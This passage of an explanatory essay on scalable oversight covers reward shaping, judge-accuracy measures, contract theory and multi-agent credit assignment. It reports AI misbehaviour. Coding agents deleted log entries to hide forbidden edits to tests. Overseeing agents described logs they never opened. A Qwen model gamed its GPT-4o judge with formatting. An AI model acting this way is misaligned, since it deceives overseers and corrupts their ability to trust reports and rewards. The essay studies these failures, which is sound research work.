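# Scalable oversight with reward shaping: how the quality of supervision changes as AI agents are added

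## Principals, agents and what good oversight means

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work nobody can check in full, because there is too much of it or it is too hard for the checker to judge. The principal is the person, firm, or sometimes trusted AI model that sets the rewards and whose goals the work should serve. Worker agents are the AI systems that do the work. An overseer, human or machine, checks their output for the principal, and is called a judge when its job is to score the output or pick a winner. Much of the research concerns one overseer and one worker, but agents now often work in teams, so the number of agents is also a variable. Few experiments vary it directly, so much of the argument relies on theorems and on models with untested assumptions.

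*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models as lead agents responsible for the work of other coding agents. Each teammate handed in a branch of code and a test log, and one teammate had deleted the log entries that revealed a forbidden edit to the tests. With a single teammate, every model opened the log and reported the deletion. In one run with sixteen teammates, Claude Opus 5.5 opened logs 1, 2, 9 and 16, then described what the log showed "in every branch" and cited particular entries of log 3, which it had never opened. Reports that described unopened logs never appeared with four teammates. With sixteen, the two Claude models produced them in 74% of runs and the two OpenAI models in none.

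The instructions and the rule about tests were the same for one teammate and for sixteen, but with sixteen, a single report covered more work and the overseer vouched for more that it had not seen. A principal who reads the report cannot tell which twelve logs went unread, and she may pass the mistake on. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a false claim about finished work can carry over into later steps or into another agent's work.

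### Training on a reward

Developers shape agents like these partly by reinforcement learning. The agent observes a situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Training then makes actions that earned more reward more likely. In a simplified example, a language model writes four programs for the same task, and a scorer gives them 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The average is 0.5, so training makes the first program more probable and the other three less so. This calculation uses only the scores, so whether a program works affects training only to the extent that the scorer detects it.

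Most tasks, unlike video games, don't come with a score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, described a standard way to train agents on such tasks. A user gives feedback on samples of the agent's behaviour, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains on the reward model's output. The method relies on the explicitly stated assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it.

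A score of this kind is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the principal wants. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) explains the need for one with an office-cleaning robot. The owner cares about how happy she would be with the office after inspecting it for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so the robot trains on something quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. The proxy matches the goal well enough until the robot optimizes the proxy hard. Then it may close its eyes or, if its reward depends on how much cleaning fluid it uses, pour bleach down the drain. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises the proxy reward without doing what the principal wants.

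*When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes an accidental case of a language model exploiting its judge. A small Qwen model was training on question answering, with GPT-4o as the judge. At around training step 400, its judged accuracy on a separate set of questions jumped from about 5% to about 95%. The gain came from a layout of headers, bullets and bold type that the judge accepted, not from better answers. Only 6.7% of the answers marked correct contained the reference answer.

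In reward shaping, a principal who notices this adds a penalty or a bonus, or redesigns the score. The new reward is still a proxy, though, and still depends on what the overseer can see.

### What "scalable oversight" names

The phrase "scalable oversight" goes back to Amodei and colleagues, who used it for cases where the designer can evaluate the true objective, for instance by having a person look carefully, but only occasionally. For example, a cleaning robot should throw out a stray candy wrapper but put aside a stray phone. Asking people whether they have lost anything would settle the doubtful cases, but the robot can't ask all day. Amodei and colleagues proposed training in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, though its performance on all of them counts, so that it has to learn which readily available signals predict the reward.

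By 2022, "scalable oversight" had acquired a second meaning. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. More time does not solve this problem, because the overseer could read everything and still not know whether it was right, but helping the overseer judge the output might. In the paper's experiment, people did better on two sets of questions when they could chat with an unreliable AI assistant than they did unaided, and better than the assistant did alone. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that if humans struggle to evaluate a task, they also struggle to confirm that an oversight method works on it.

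The sixteen logs are a problem of the older kind. The leading models reported the deletion whenever they opened the altered log, so their misses came from incomplete coverage rather than a lack of skill. Agents make incomplete coverage routine. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) include it in their definition of an agentic system, in which human oversight is far less frequent than the system's actions.

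### Three places to add an agent

The effect of an extra agent on supervision depends heavily on its role. It can be another worker, another member of a panel of overseers who all judge the same piece of work, or another level in nested oversight, where each overseer checks a somewhat stronger system, which then becomes the next overseer.

Suppose an overseer has time to read one piece of work and spots a violation in it 80% of the time. The number of agents then increases from one to three.

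- With three workers, the overseer reads one piece in three, picked at random, and catches any given violation with probability 0.8 / 3, or about 27%.
- With three overseers on one piece of work, any of whom can raise the alarm, a violation escapes only if all three miss it. If their misses are independent, that happens with probability 0.2³, and the panel catches 99.2%.
- With three links in a chain that works only if every link holds, and an 80% chance for each link, the principal's control reaches the far end with probability 0.8³, or about 51%.

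All three results depend on shaky assumptions. The overseer of three workers might read faster or choose well which piece to open. The panel's 99.2% comes with more false alarms, because three overseers who each wrongly flag 10% of good work will together flag 27% of it. Independence is also hard to achieve. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) took answers to school mathematics problems from a model trained to win a judge's approval and showed them to three judges from different model families. All three judges accepted 581 of the wrong answers (55%), whereas independent judges would all have accepted about 497.

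*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier measurements on four games. In all four, nested oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. This result concerns the strength of the overseen system, so it does not directly show the effect of adding another link to a chain of oversight.

Debate and amplification are two well-known proposals that use extra agents to help with supervision. In debate, one agent argues against another's answer before a judge. In amplification, assistants answer parts of a hard question, and a model trains on the combined answers.

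### Measures of oversight quality

Oversight quality is how closely the overseer's verdicts, and the rewards based on them, match the truth about the work. The overseer's confidence is a poor guide to it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects which passed the available checks, and participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. Measuring oversight quality therefore requires an independent record of the truth, such as unit tests, an answer key or a log that the experimenters know to be false. Many of the experiments use mathematics and code for this reason, so it is unclear how well their results carry over to work without an answer key.

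The simplest measure of oversight quality is the over-reward gap, which is the overseer's score minus the true score. A positive gap means the principal is rewarding work more than it deserves. Park's Stanford course project, *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, used this measure on coding agents whose monitor never saw the unit tests. One program was supposed to count every occurrence of a string but missed the overlapping ones. It failed the tests, so its true score was 0, but the monitor gave it 0.8.

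Where the overseer only accepts or rejects, Zhou splits the average gap into two parts:

gap = (1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR

Here a is the share of work that is correct, FPR (the false-positive rate) is the share of wrong work that the judge accepts, and FNR (the false-negative rate) is the share of correct work that it rejects. FPR cannot exceed 1, so for any judge the gap cannot exceed 1 − a. When workers are nearly always right, the judge can over-reward them only slightly. In Zhou's main experiment the workers were mostly wrong, so the gap could be much larger. The judge accepted 94% of answers when 20% were correct, a gap of 0.74.

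The minus sign in the formula is a weakness of the measure, because a judge's two kinds of error can cancel. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures the correlation between verdicts and truth, does not have this problem. Write TP for correct work accepted, TN for wrong work rejected, FP for wrong work accepted and FN for correct work rejected. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

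A value of 1 means every verdict is right, 0 means the verdicts carry no information about the truth, and −1 means every verdict is wrong.

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares two AI judges, G-Eval and RubricForge, on 62 runs from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Of these runs, 52 failed and 10 succeeded.

| | G-Eval | RubricForge |
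|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted (TP) | 2 | 2 |
| Successes rejected (FN) | 8 | 8 |
| Failures accepted (FP) | 9 | 6 |
| Failures rejected (TN) | 43 | 46 |
| Over-reward gap | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| MCC | 0.03 | 0.09 |

G-Eval accepted 11 runs where 10 deserved it, so its gap is 1/62. RubricForge accepted 8, for a gap of −2/62. By this measure both judges look nearly perfect. For RubricForge the correlation is (2 × 46 − 6 × 8) / √(8 × 10 × 52 × 54), which is 44/474, or 0.09, and G-Eval does worse. Both are close to useless at telling success from failure, and their gaps are small only because failures that got through roughly balance successes that did not. Plain accuracy misleads in another way. RubricForge gets 77% of its verdicts right, and a judge that rejected everything would get 84%. (With ten successes in the sample, all of these figures are rough.)

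Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, chose MCC because it uses all four cells and is less distorted than accuracy when one outcome is rare. Their working definition of reward hacking is a fall in the judge's MCC during training. In their baseline, which trained one model against a fixed judge, reward rose while MCC and answer accuracy fell. A judge that tests well before training may therefore perform poorly by the end.

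MCC treats wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections alike, but a principal often should not. Elasky and colleagues note that accepting a wrong answer teaches the worker that flawed reasoning is rewarded, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. The more harmful error also seems to be the more common one. *OSReward* (2026) reports three wrongful acceptances for every wrongful rejection among judges of agents that operate computers. This is why there is interest in a one-sided measure, the share of violations caught (1 − FPR). RubricForge caught 46 of 52 failures, or 88%. A judge that rejects everything scores 100%, so this measure means little unless the share of good work rejected is reported too.

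Wu and colleagues calculate the false all-clear rate over whole reports. A report counts as a false all-clear when the overseer leaves at least one log unopened, fails to report the deletion, and still makes a claim about every log. An overseer that reads four logs and says so may also miss the deletion, but its report is not a false all-clear, and the principal knows where to look next.

### Does the truth pay better than a lie?

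Those measures describe the overseer's verdicts and reports. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measure the incentive that a whole oversight protocol creates for the agent. They run the protocol twice on a question with two possible answers, once with the agent arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Let p(true) be the probability that the judge gives the true answer in the first run, and p(false) the probability it gives the false answer in the second. The agent score difference is

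ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is about 0.29. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. When the difference is zero, an agent scores as well by lying as by telling the truth.

The argument for ASD uses an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the agent picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so a judge under OpenTrust would be over 90% accurate even though there would be no oversight. ASD would be zero, because the judge believes the agent with probability 1 whether it argues for the truth or a lie.

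A trial on 100 such problems used GPT-4o-mini as judge and a squared-error version of the score, which works out at 2 × (p(true) − p(false)) and so has a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, compared with 1.24 when the judge heard no agent and 1.23 when it heard a single one-sided argument. When the judge could question a lone advocate, the score fell to between 0.28 and 0.37, so this judge was easier to fool when it talked to the agent than when it ignored it. The trial was small and used only one judge model. It also relied on instructing agents to argue for the wrong answer, which assumes that a model lying on request resembles one that lies for its own advantage.

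### Good output and good oversight

OpenTrust with an honest agent gives the principal good answers but no protection. Conversely, a sharp overseer may mark a weak team's bad work quite accurately. Adding agents can change output quality and oversight quality by different amounts, or in opposite directions, so an experiment that records only one leaves the other unknown. *AI-Supervisor* (2026), for example, varies the number of agents that look for gaps in existing research. The mean score of the gaps they agree on rises from 2.97 with one agent to 3.39 with three, then falls to 3.19 with seven. These scores measure output quality but don't show whether a supervisor could have told the good findings from the bad.

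In Park's results, moving from one coding agent to a team of three, each rewarded with the team's full score, raised the share of held-out problems solved from 0.42 to 0.50. The monitor's score rose more, from 0.58 to 0.75, so the over-reward gap between the two widened from 0.16 to 0.25. The standard errors are wide (0.11 and 0.06 on the shares solved, 0.08 and 0.07 on the gaps), so neither change is well established. If both changes are real, the team wrote better code than the single agent, but its monitor overestimated the code's quality by more.

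## Changing what an agent does by adding rewards

A principal may add to an agent's reward to help it learn faster what its reward already favours, or to change what it does. If she only wants faster learning, the added reward should leave the agent's best behaviour unchanged. If she wants different behaviour, the added reward has to outweigh whatever the agent gives up by changing.

### Guidance that leaves the goal alone

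Carelessly added rewards can lead an agent to pursue them instead of its goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes how Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a target. They rewarded the agent for driving towards the target but did not penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

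Klassen's lecture slides illustrate the problem with four positions in a row and a goal at the end. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal, a step forward and a step back give a net reward of (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1. An agent that moves back and forth between two positions forever therefore collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

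Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for changes in potential. For a move from s to s′ the extra reward is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step the agent waits for it. In Klassen's example γ is 1 and the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns an extra 3, but a step back now loses an extra 3, so the round trip yields −2, as it did without a bonus.

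The general proof adds up the extra rewards along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T, discounting each one:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) approaches zero as the path gets longer, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence where it starts, so shaping changes the total for every policy (a rule for choosing actions) by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Tasks that end also require that the last term not depend on what the agent did, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains. Designers usually ensure this by setting the potential of every end state to zero.

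Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of shaping reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. No other form is therefore safe in all environments, though Bahrpeyma points out that this does not make every other bonus harmful.

A good potential estimates how much reward lies ahead. In a grid where each move gives a reward of −1 and succeeds 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. If the potential of each state equalled its true value under the best policy, the agent could find the best action by looking one step ahead. Poor potentials slow learning, but in the single-agent theory they do not change which policy is best.

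This guarantee is a limitation when the principal's proxy reward is faulty. The small Qwen model described earlier won the judge's approval by using headers and bold type, and this trick would still work after potential-based shaping. A well-chosen potential might even help the model learn the trick sooner.

### Guiding several learners

With several agents, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore studied Nash equilibria, combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Their proof holds all but one agent's policies fixed and applies the telescoping sum to the remaining agent's rewards. Shaping shifts that agent's total by −Φ(s₀) whatever it does, so its best responses don't change. The equilibria therefore stay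 the same for any number of agents, whether the designer shapes rewards for one agent or all of them.

A game can have several equilibria, though, and shaping can affect which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with two agents. The first agent chose between a safe option worth 9 and a stage where the two earned 10 for matching actions and lost 10 for mismatched ones. Without shaping, the agents reached the best outcome 72% of the time. This rose to 100% with a potential that increased towards matching, and fell to 0% with one that increased towards mismatching. The agents shaped towards mismatching settled on the safe option, because mismatching is not an equilibrium. A fourth set of agents received bonuses that were not potential-based, including 30 for entering the mismatch state. These agents learned to mismatch, because the bonus outweighed the loss of 10.

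Bahrpeyma describes a later extension that allows potentials to change during training, as they would if an overseer revised her guidance. The intermediate potentials still cancel when the added rewards are summed, provided that each reward uses the old state's potential at the time the agent left it and the new state's potential at the time the agent arrived. A training program that replays old experience can break this pairing if it updates only one of the two potentials.

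### Buying a different choice

Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, study bonuses that are meant to change behaviour. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent that moves from state to state by choosing actions.) The agent has its own reward R_A and the principal has a different reward R_P, which depends on what the agent does. The principal moves first. She attaches a bonus R_B(s, a) to each action a in each state s, subject to two rules:

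R_B(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a, and Σ R_B(s, a) ≤ B

B is the principal's budget. The agent picks the policy that maximizes total R_A + R_B, and the principal receives the total R_P from that policy. If several policies are equally good for the agent, it picks the one she prefers. This assumption favors her, but she can do without it by adding a tiny extra bonus to break the tie.

In their first example nothing is random, so each policy is just a path. Three paths matter:

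| Path | Agent's own reward | Principal's reward | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's default | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| A compromise | 7 | 3.5 | 1 |
| The principal's favourite | 6 | 5 | 2 |

With a budget of 1, the principal puts the whole bonus on a step that belongs only to the compromise path. The agent now gets 7 + 1 = 8 on that path, the same as on its default, and it switches. The principal's reward rises from 2 to 3.5. She cannot induce her favourite path, because the agent would get only 6 + 1 = 7 there. In problems without randomness, a principal with budget B can induce a path if and only if the agent's reward on it, before the bonus, is at most B below its reward on its default.

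A bonus that is slightly too small can fail to change what the agent does. With a bonus of 0.9 on the compromise path, the agent would get 7.9 there and stay with its default. The principal therefore has to know the agent's own rewards quite precisely, and the model assumes that she does.

Finding the best bonus is hard once she has many behaviours to choose from. In a second example, chance sends the agent to one of N situations. In situation i, the agent can do nothing, or it can do something that costs it cᵢ and gives the principal vᵢ. A bonus of cᵢ buys the useful behaviour and anything less buys nothing. The principal's problem is then

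maximize (1/N) Σ xᵢvᵢ subject to Σ xᵢcᵢ ≤ B, where each xᵢ is 0 or 1

This is the knapsack problem, in which a traveller packs the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. Suppose the budget is 10 and three behaviours use 6, 5 and 5 units of it, with values 9, 7 and 7. The first gives the most value per unit of budget, but choosing it leaves only 4 units, too few for either of the others. Choosing the other two yields 14 instead of 9. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Since any knapsack problem can be rewritten as a choice of bonus, choosing the best bonus is NP-hard too.

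Ben-Porat and colleagues give two approximation algorithms for restricted settings:

- STAR works on trees, where only one route leads to each state but chance may affect each step. With a slightly larger budget, B(1 + α), it gives the principal at least as much as the best possible bonus under B. It works backwards from the ends of the tree. The cheapest bonus that makes the agent switch leaves it exactly as well off as before, so the price of changing one action doesn't depend on the bonuses further along.
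- DFAR works where nothing is random and the task lasts at most H steps. If all rewards are multiples of some small number ε, it finds the best bonus exactly. Otherwise, with a budget of B + Hε, it comes within Hε of the best result for B. For five steps and ε = 0.01, both the extra budget and the possible loss are 0.05.

The guarantees are theorems. The experiments ran DFAR on 10,000 randomly generated problems, so they tested the algorithm rather than any trained AI system.

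### More agents under one budget

The model of Ben-Porat and colleagues has a single agent. As an illustration, suppose that each behaviour the principal might buy belongs to a separate worker agent. Every worker faces the three paths in the table, the workers don't affect one another, and the budget is 4 however many there are. The principal can then move four workers to the compromise path. (She could instead move two to her favourite path, for the same total.)

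| Workers | Workers who switch | Share who switch | Principal's average reward per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 100% | 3.50 |
| 8 | 4 | 50% | 2.75 |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 2.38 |

The principal's total reward still rises, from 14 to 38, but a growing majority of the workers do what they would have done anyway. In general, if switching each worker takes c in added reward, a budget of B can switch at most a fraction B/(nc) of n workers. The example is invented, and this arithmetic does not prove a general result about teams. If some workers needed less added reward to switch than others, the principal would start with them, and the average would fall more slowly.

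### When artificial rewards cost something

A training reward is only a number in a computer, so a developer can issue as many as she likes. Ben-Porat and colleagues show that a principal with no budget limit can get an agent to follow any policy she wants by offering, for each action she wants, exactly what the agent would give up by taking it. A developer who controls the training of her own agents is close to this position. If her sixteen workers are copies of one model, she can also change them all with one round of training, so the shrinking share in the table does not apply.

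Money matters when the agents belong to someone else. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) argue that AI agents are typically hosted by different parties, and that reward shaping usually assumes control over every agent's training and overlooks the cost of intervening. A firm that hires other firms' agents has to pay them (or their owners) with something they value.

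Even when a developer has full control, somebody has to check whether the agent did what the bonus rewards. A bonus for leaving test logs intact is free to issue, but an overseer who opens only four of sixteen logs has evidence for awarding it in only those four cases. One extension of the budget model partly represents this by letting a bonus use more of the budget when the action it rewards is hard to verify. But the model still assumes that the bonus goes to the right action. If the overseer misjudges what the agent did, a larger bonus strengthens the wrong incentive.

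### Paying for results when actions are hidden

Contract theory, a branch of economics, starts from the case where the principal can't see the action at all. A contract sets a payment for each possible outcome, and the payments can't be negative. One of the examples in Ivanov and colleagues shows what the missing information costs. The agent can make an effort, at a cost to itself of 0.8, and the good outcome then follows with probability 0.9. Without effort it follows with probability 0.1. Take a single decision of this kind, and let b be the payment for the good outcome. The agent makes the effort if

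0.9b − 0.8 ≥ 0.1b

so b must be at least 1, and the expected payment is 0.9. If the principal could see the effort, she could pay 0.8 for it directly. Paying for results costs her an eighth more.

Ivanov and colleagues extend such contracts to agents that learn over many steps. The principal and the agent take turns improving their policies, each responding to the other's latest one. With one agent and a task of T steps, this procedure provably reaches an equilibrium within T + 1 rounds.

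With several agents, a contract has to set a payment for every combination of their actions. If each agent has five possible actions, the contract needs 25 payments per agent for a team of two and almost ten million per agent for a team of ten. To avoid listing them all, the principal in the paper's implementation recommends an action to each agent and calculates the payments after the agents have acted. She aims to set payments that make following the recommendation each agent's best choice, whatever the others do. This version no longer allows for hidden actions, so the overseer must be able to see what every agent did.

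The experiment used a game in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a 7 × 7 grid. Each agent earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour, so the pair does best if each leaves the other's coins alone. Selfish agents don't learn to do this. The learned payments raised the pair to the best possible joint score and totalled just over 30% of that score. New agents, trained from scratch under the same payments, did about as well and followed the recommendations in 80% to 90% of states. A simpler scheme paid out the same total but set each payment as a fixed share of the score. It did much worse because it paid too much in some states and too little in others. These results were measured with only two agents.

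Later experiments have not gone far beyond pairs of agents. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) trains a neural network to produce contracts for two-player games with up to 16 actions per player. Its authors knew of no earlier algorithm for several agents that could be run in practice.

### What the theory gives for larger teams

*Budget-Feasible Contracts* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2025) proves theorems about larger teams working on a project that either succeeds or fails. The principal can't see who works and pays only if the project succeeds. In an invented example, each agent who works has an independent 50% chance of solving the problem, one solution is enough, and working costs an agent 4% of what success is worth to the principal. A lone agent raises the chance of success by 0.5, so it must be promised 0.04 / 0.5 = 8% of that value. In a team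 of two, each agent's effort adds only 0.25, so each needs 16%. In a team of three, it adds 0.125, so each needs 32%, and together they take 96%. Agents who partly duplicate each other's work are expensive to motivate with payments for a shared result, which is one reason to treat team size as a choice.

Feldman and colleagues also put a limit on the "price of frugality", which compares the best result under a budget B with the best under a smaller budget b. With n agents, the ratio between the two is at most of the order of

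min(B/b, n)

The theorem requires that even the smaller budget can motivate any one agent working alone, and it covers teams with diminishing returns, among others. If the budget is cut to a quarter, the principal keeps at least a quarter of the value, up to a constant factor. The comparison holds the team fixed, so it does not directly show what happens when agents are added under the same budget. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025), a survey, also reports an efficient method that guarantees a constant fraction of the best result for a principal who may contract with at most k agents.

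Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, reverse what the principal knows. She sees who contributes, as a video platform does, but not what contributing costs them. Their rule divides a fixed budget B according to how much value would disappear without each agent (a form of credit assignment). If v(S) is the value of the group S that takes part, agent i receives

B × [v(S) − v(S without i)] / v(S)

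Assume again that returns diminish, and let λ be the largest single agent's cost as a share of the budget. If the principal knew all the costs, the best value she could get from the budget would be at most (2 − λ)/(1 − λ) times what she gets at equilibrium. For λ = 0.1 that is about 2.1, regardless of the number of agents. The bound also approaches 2 for small λ when the agents use standard learning algorithms instead of starting at an equilibrium.

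This guarantee doesn't contradict the shrinking share in the earlier table, because it compares the rule with the best result the same budget could achieve, which may still cover only a few of the agents. The guarantee also depends on each agent's cost being small relative to the budget. If one agent's cost can be as large as the whole budget, the worst-case loss under any non-random rule grows at least in proportion to √n. A rule that randomly chooses between paying by contribution and paying a single agent limits the worst-case loss to a factor of 3.

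### Learning what the agents want

Most of these calculations require facts about the agents that a principal may not have. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) considers a principal who does not initially know the agents' preferences and infers them from how the agents respond to payments. With n agents, the smallest total payment that suffices in the worst case is roughly proportional to the number of rounds she needs. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) studies settings where the principal and the agents are all learning at once. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) considers a principal who must work out what a single agent believes about its environment, because its beliefs differ from hers.

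*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) tests the idea with language models. The agent decides whether to solve mathematics problems with a small Llama model or a larger one, and the principal offers it a share of the proceeds. The principal tries 21 possible shares over 3,000 episodes and settles on one close to the theoretical best. This task is easier than a real principal's because there is only one agent, and the agent has finished training, so its responses to a given share do not change while the principal is learning.

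## Dividing one reward among many agents

When several agents write one program, the tests or the judge usually produce a single score for all of them, but training needs a score for each agent. Credit assignment is the rule that turns the team's score into individual ones. A poor rule can weaken each agent's incentive to do good work. It can also make the effect of one agent's work hard to separate from that of the others.

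### Free-riding in teams that split their output

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied this problem for human teams in which nobody can observe individual effort, only the total output. Suppose that each unit of effort produces output worth q, that an effort of e costs the agent ce²/2, and that n agents split the output equally. Agent i then receives

(q/n)(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) − ceᵢ²/2

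An extra unit of effort brings the agent q/n and costs it ceᵢ, so it stops at an effort of q/(nc). An agent that kept everything it produced would go on to q/c. With q = 10 and c = 1, the model gives these results:

| Agents | Effort per agent | Team output | Output minus effort costs | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 5 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 100 | 87.5 | 200 |
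| 16 | 0.625 | 100 | 96.9 | 800 |

Sixteen agents produce no more than one agent does alone, and unequal shares don't solve the problem. Holmstrom proved that no rule for dividing exactly the team's output makes the best effort levels an equilibrium. Border (2004) explains the proof in *Moral hazard in teams*. At the best effort levels, an agent that slacks enough to lower output by a tiny amount ε saves about ε in effort. To deter it, the rule must cut its pay by at least that much. Nobody knows who slacked, so the rule has to cut all n agents' pay, by about nε in total. But if the rule always pays out exactly what the team produced, total pay falls by only ε.

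The principal can escape this by keeping some of the output. With four agents, she could pay each of them 60 if output reaches 400, and nothing otherwise. Each agent then works at the best level of 10, which costs it 50, because it would lose the whole 60 if it slacked. She keeps the other 160. Nobody working is also an equilibrium here, and random errors in measuring output would make such a sharp threshold risky. Holmstrom saw running incentive schemes that don't balance the budget as a new role for the principal. Even so, Rasmusen and Zenger (1990) found in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the principal sees only joint output.

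### Why a training reward is different

A developer can issue training rewards freely, so she can give all sixteen agents the full score. An extra unit of effort then brings each agent q instead of q/n, and the best effort returns to q/c for any n. Effort may also carry no penalty, because a language model in training loses nothing by writing a more careful answer unless the reward penalizes length or computation. Holmstrom's result therefore applies much less strongly inside one developer's training run than among agents that belong to different firms.

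Trained teams can still include agents that do very little. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied pairs in which one agent plans and the other carries out the reasoning, with a single reward for the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often left its turn blank or copied the planner. To measure an agent's influence, they blocked the model's access to that agent's message and recorded how much the predictions for the next message changed. The reasoning agent's influence had fallen sharply, and the pair's score on a mathematics test had slipped from 75.0 to 74.4.

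Zhang and colleagues trace much of this apparent free-riding to a formula in the training method, which divides each conversation's contribution by its number of turns. If a two-turn and a four-turn conversation earn the same reward, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short one and 1/4 in the long one. Training therefore favours short conversations, and conversations with a lazy agent tend to be short early in training. Removing the division reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

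### Noise from the other agents

Giving every agent the full team score restores the incentive but makes the reward harder to learn from. Suppose each of n agents writes one part of a program, each part works half the time, and the team's score is the number of working parts. When one agent's part works, the score is higher by 1. But the other parts succeed and fail at random, which adds variation with a standard deviation of ½√(n − 1), or 0.5 in a team of two and 1.9 in a team of sixteen. Measuring one agent's effect equally well therefore takes about fifteen times as many attempts in the larger team.

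Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, prove a general version. Training repeatedly estimates a gradient, the direction in which to adjust an agent's parameters. The other agents' choices increase the variance of that estimate by at most

(n − 1)(εB)² / (1 − γ²)

Here ε is the largest effect that any single agent's action can have on the expected reward, B limits how sharply the agent's action probabilities respond to its parameters, and γ is the discount factor. This is an upper bound, so the noise can grow in proportion to the number of agents but doesn't have to.

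### Ways to assign credit

Write z for everything the agents did and G(z) for the team's score. Under a shared reward, every agent receives G(z). A difference reward pays agent i only for the change it made:

D_i = G(z) − G(z without i)

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* applies this idea to 168 agents that each choose a night of the week to attend an event. In a team that large, each agent would probably learn very little from the overall reward. Some versions replace the agent's action with a default action instead of removing the agent. Either way, the subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent i did, so any action that raises D_i raises G by the same amount. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that every reward of this form stays aligned with the team's score. In the example of the working parts, the subtraction cancels all the other parts,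 so the noise disappears for a team of any size.

Difference rewards don't necessarily add up to the team's score. If two agents independently find the same bug, removing either one doesn't change the score, so both receive 0. If a repair needs both agents, removing either one makes it fail, so both receive full credit. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* that once agents interact, no single number per agent can account for the value of every possible group. Developers can still use difference rewards because training rewards don't have to sum to the team's score.

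Removing an agent usually means running the task again, which isn't always possible. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, faced this in the video game StarCraft, where they could not replay a battle with one soldier acting differently. Their method, COMA, trains a second network (the critic) to estimate Q, the total reward to expect from any combination of actions. Agent i's credit is

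A_i = Q(z) − Σ π_i(a) × Q(z with i's action replaced by a)

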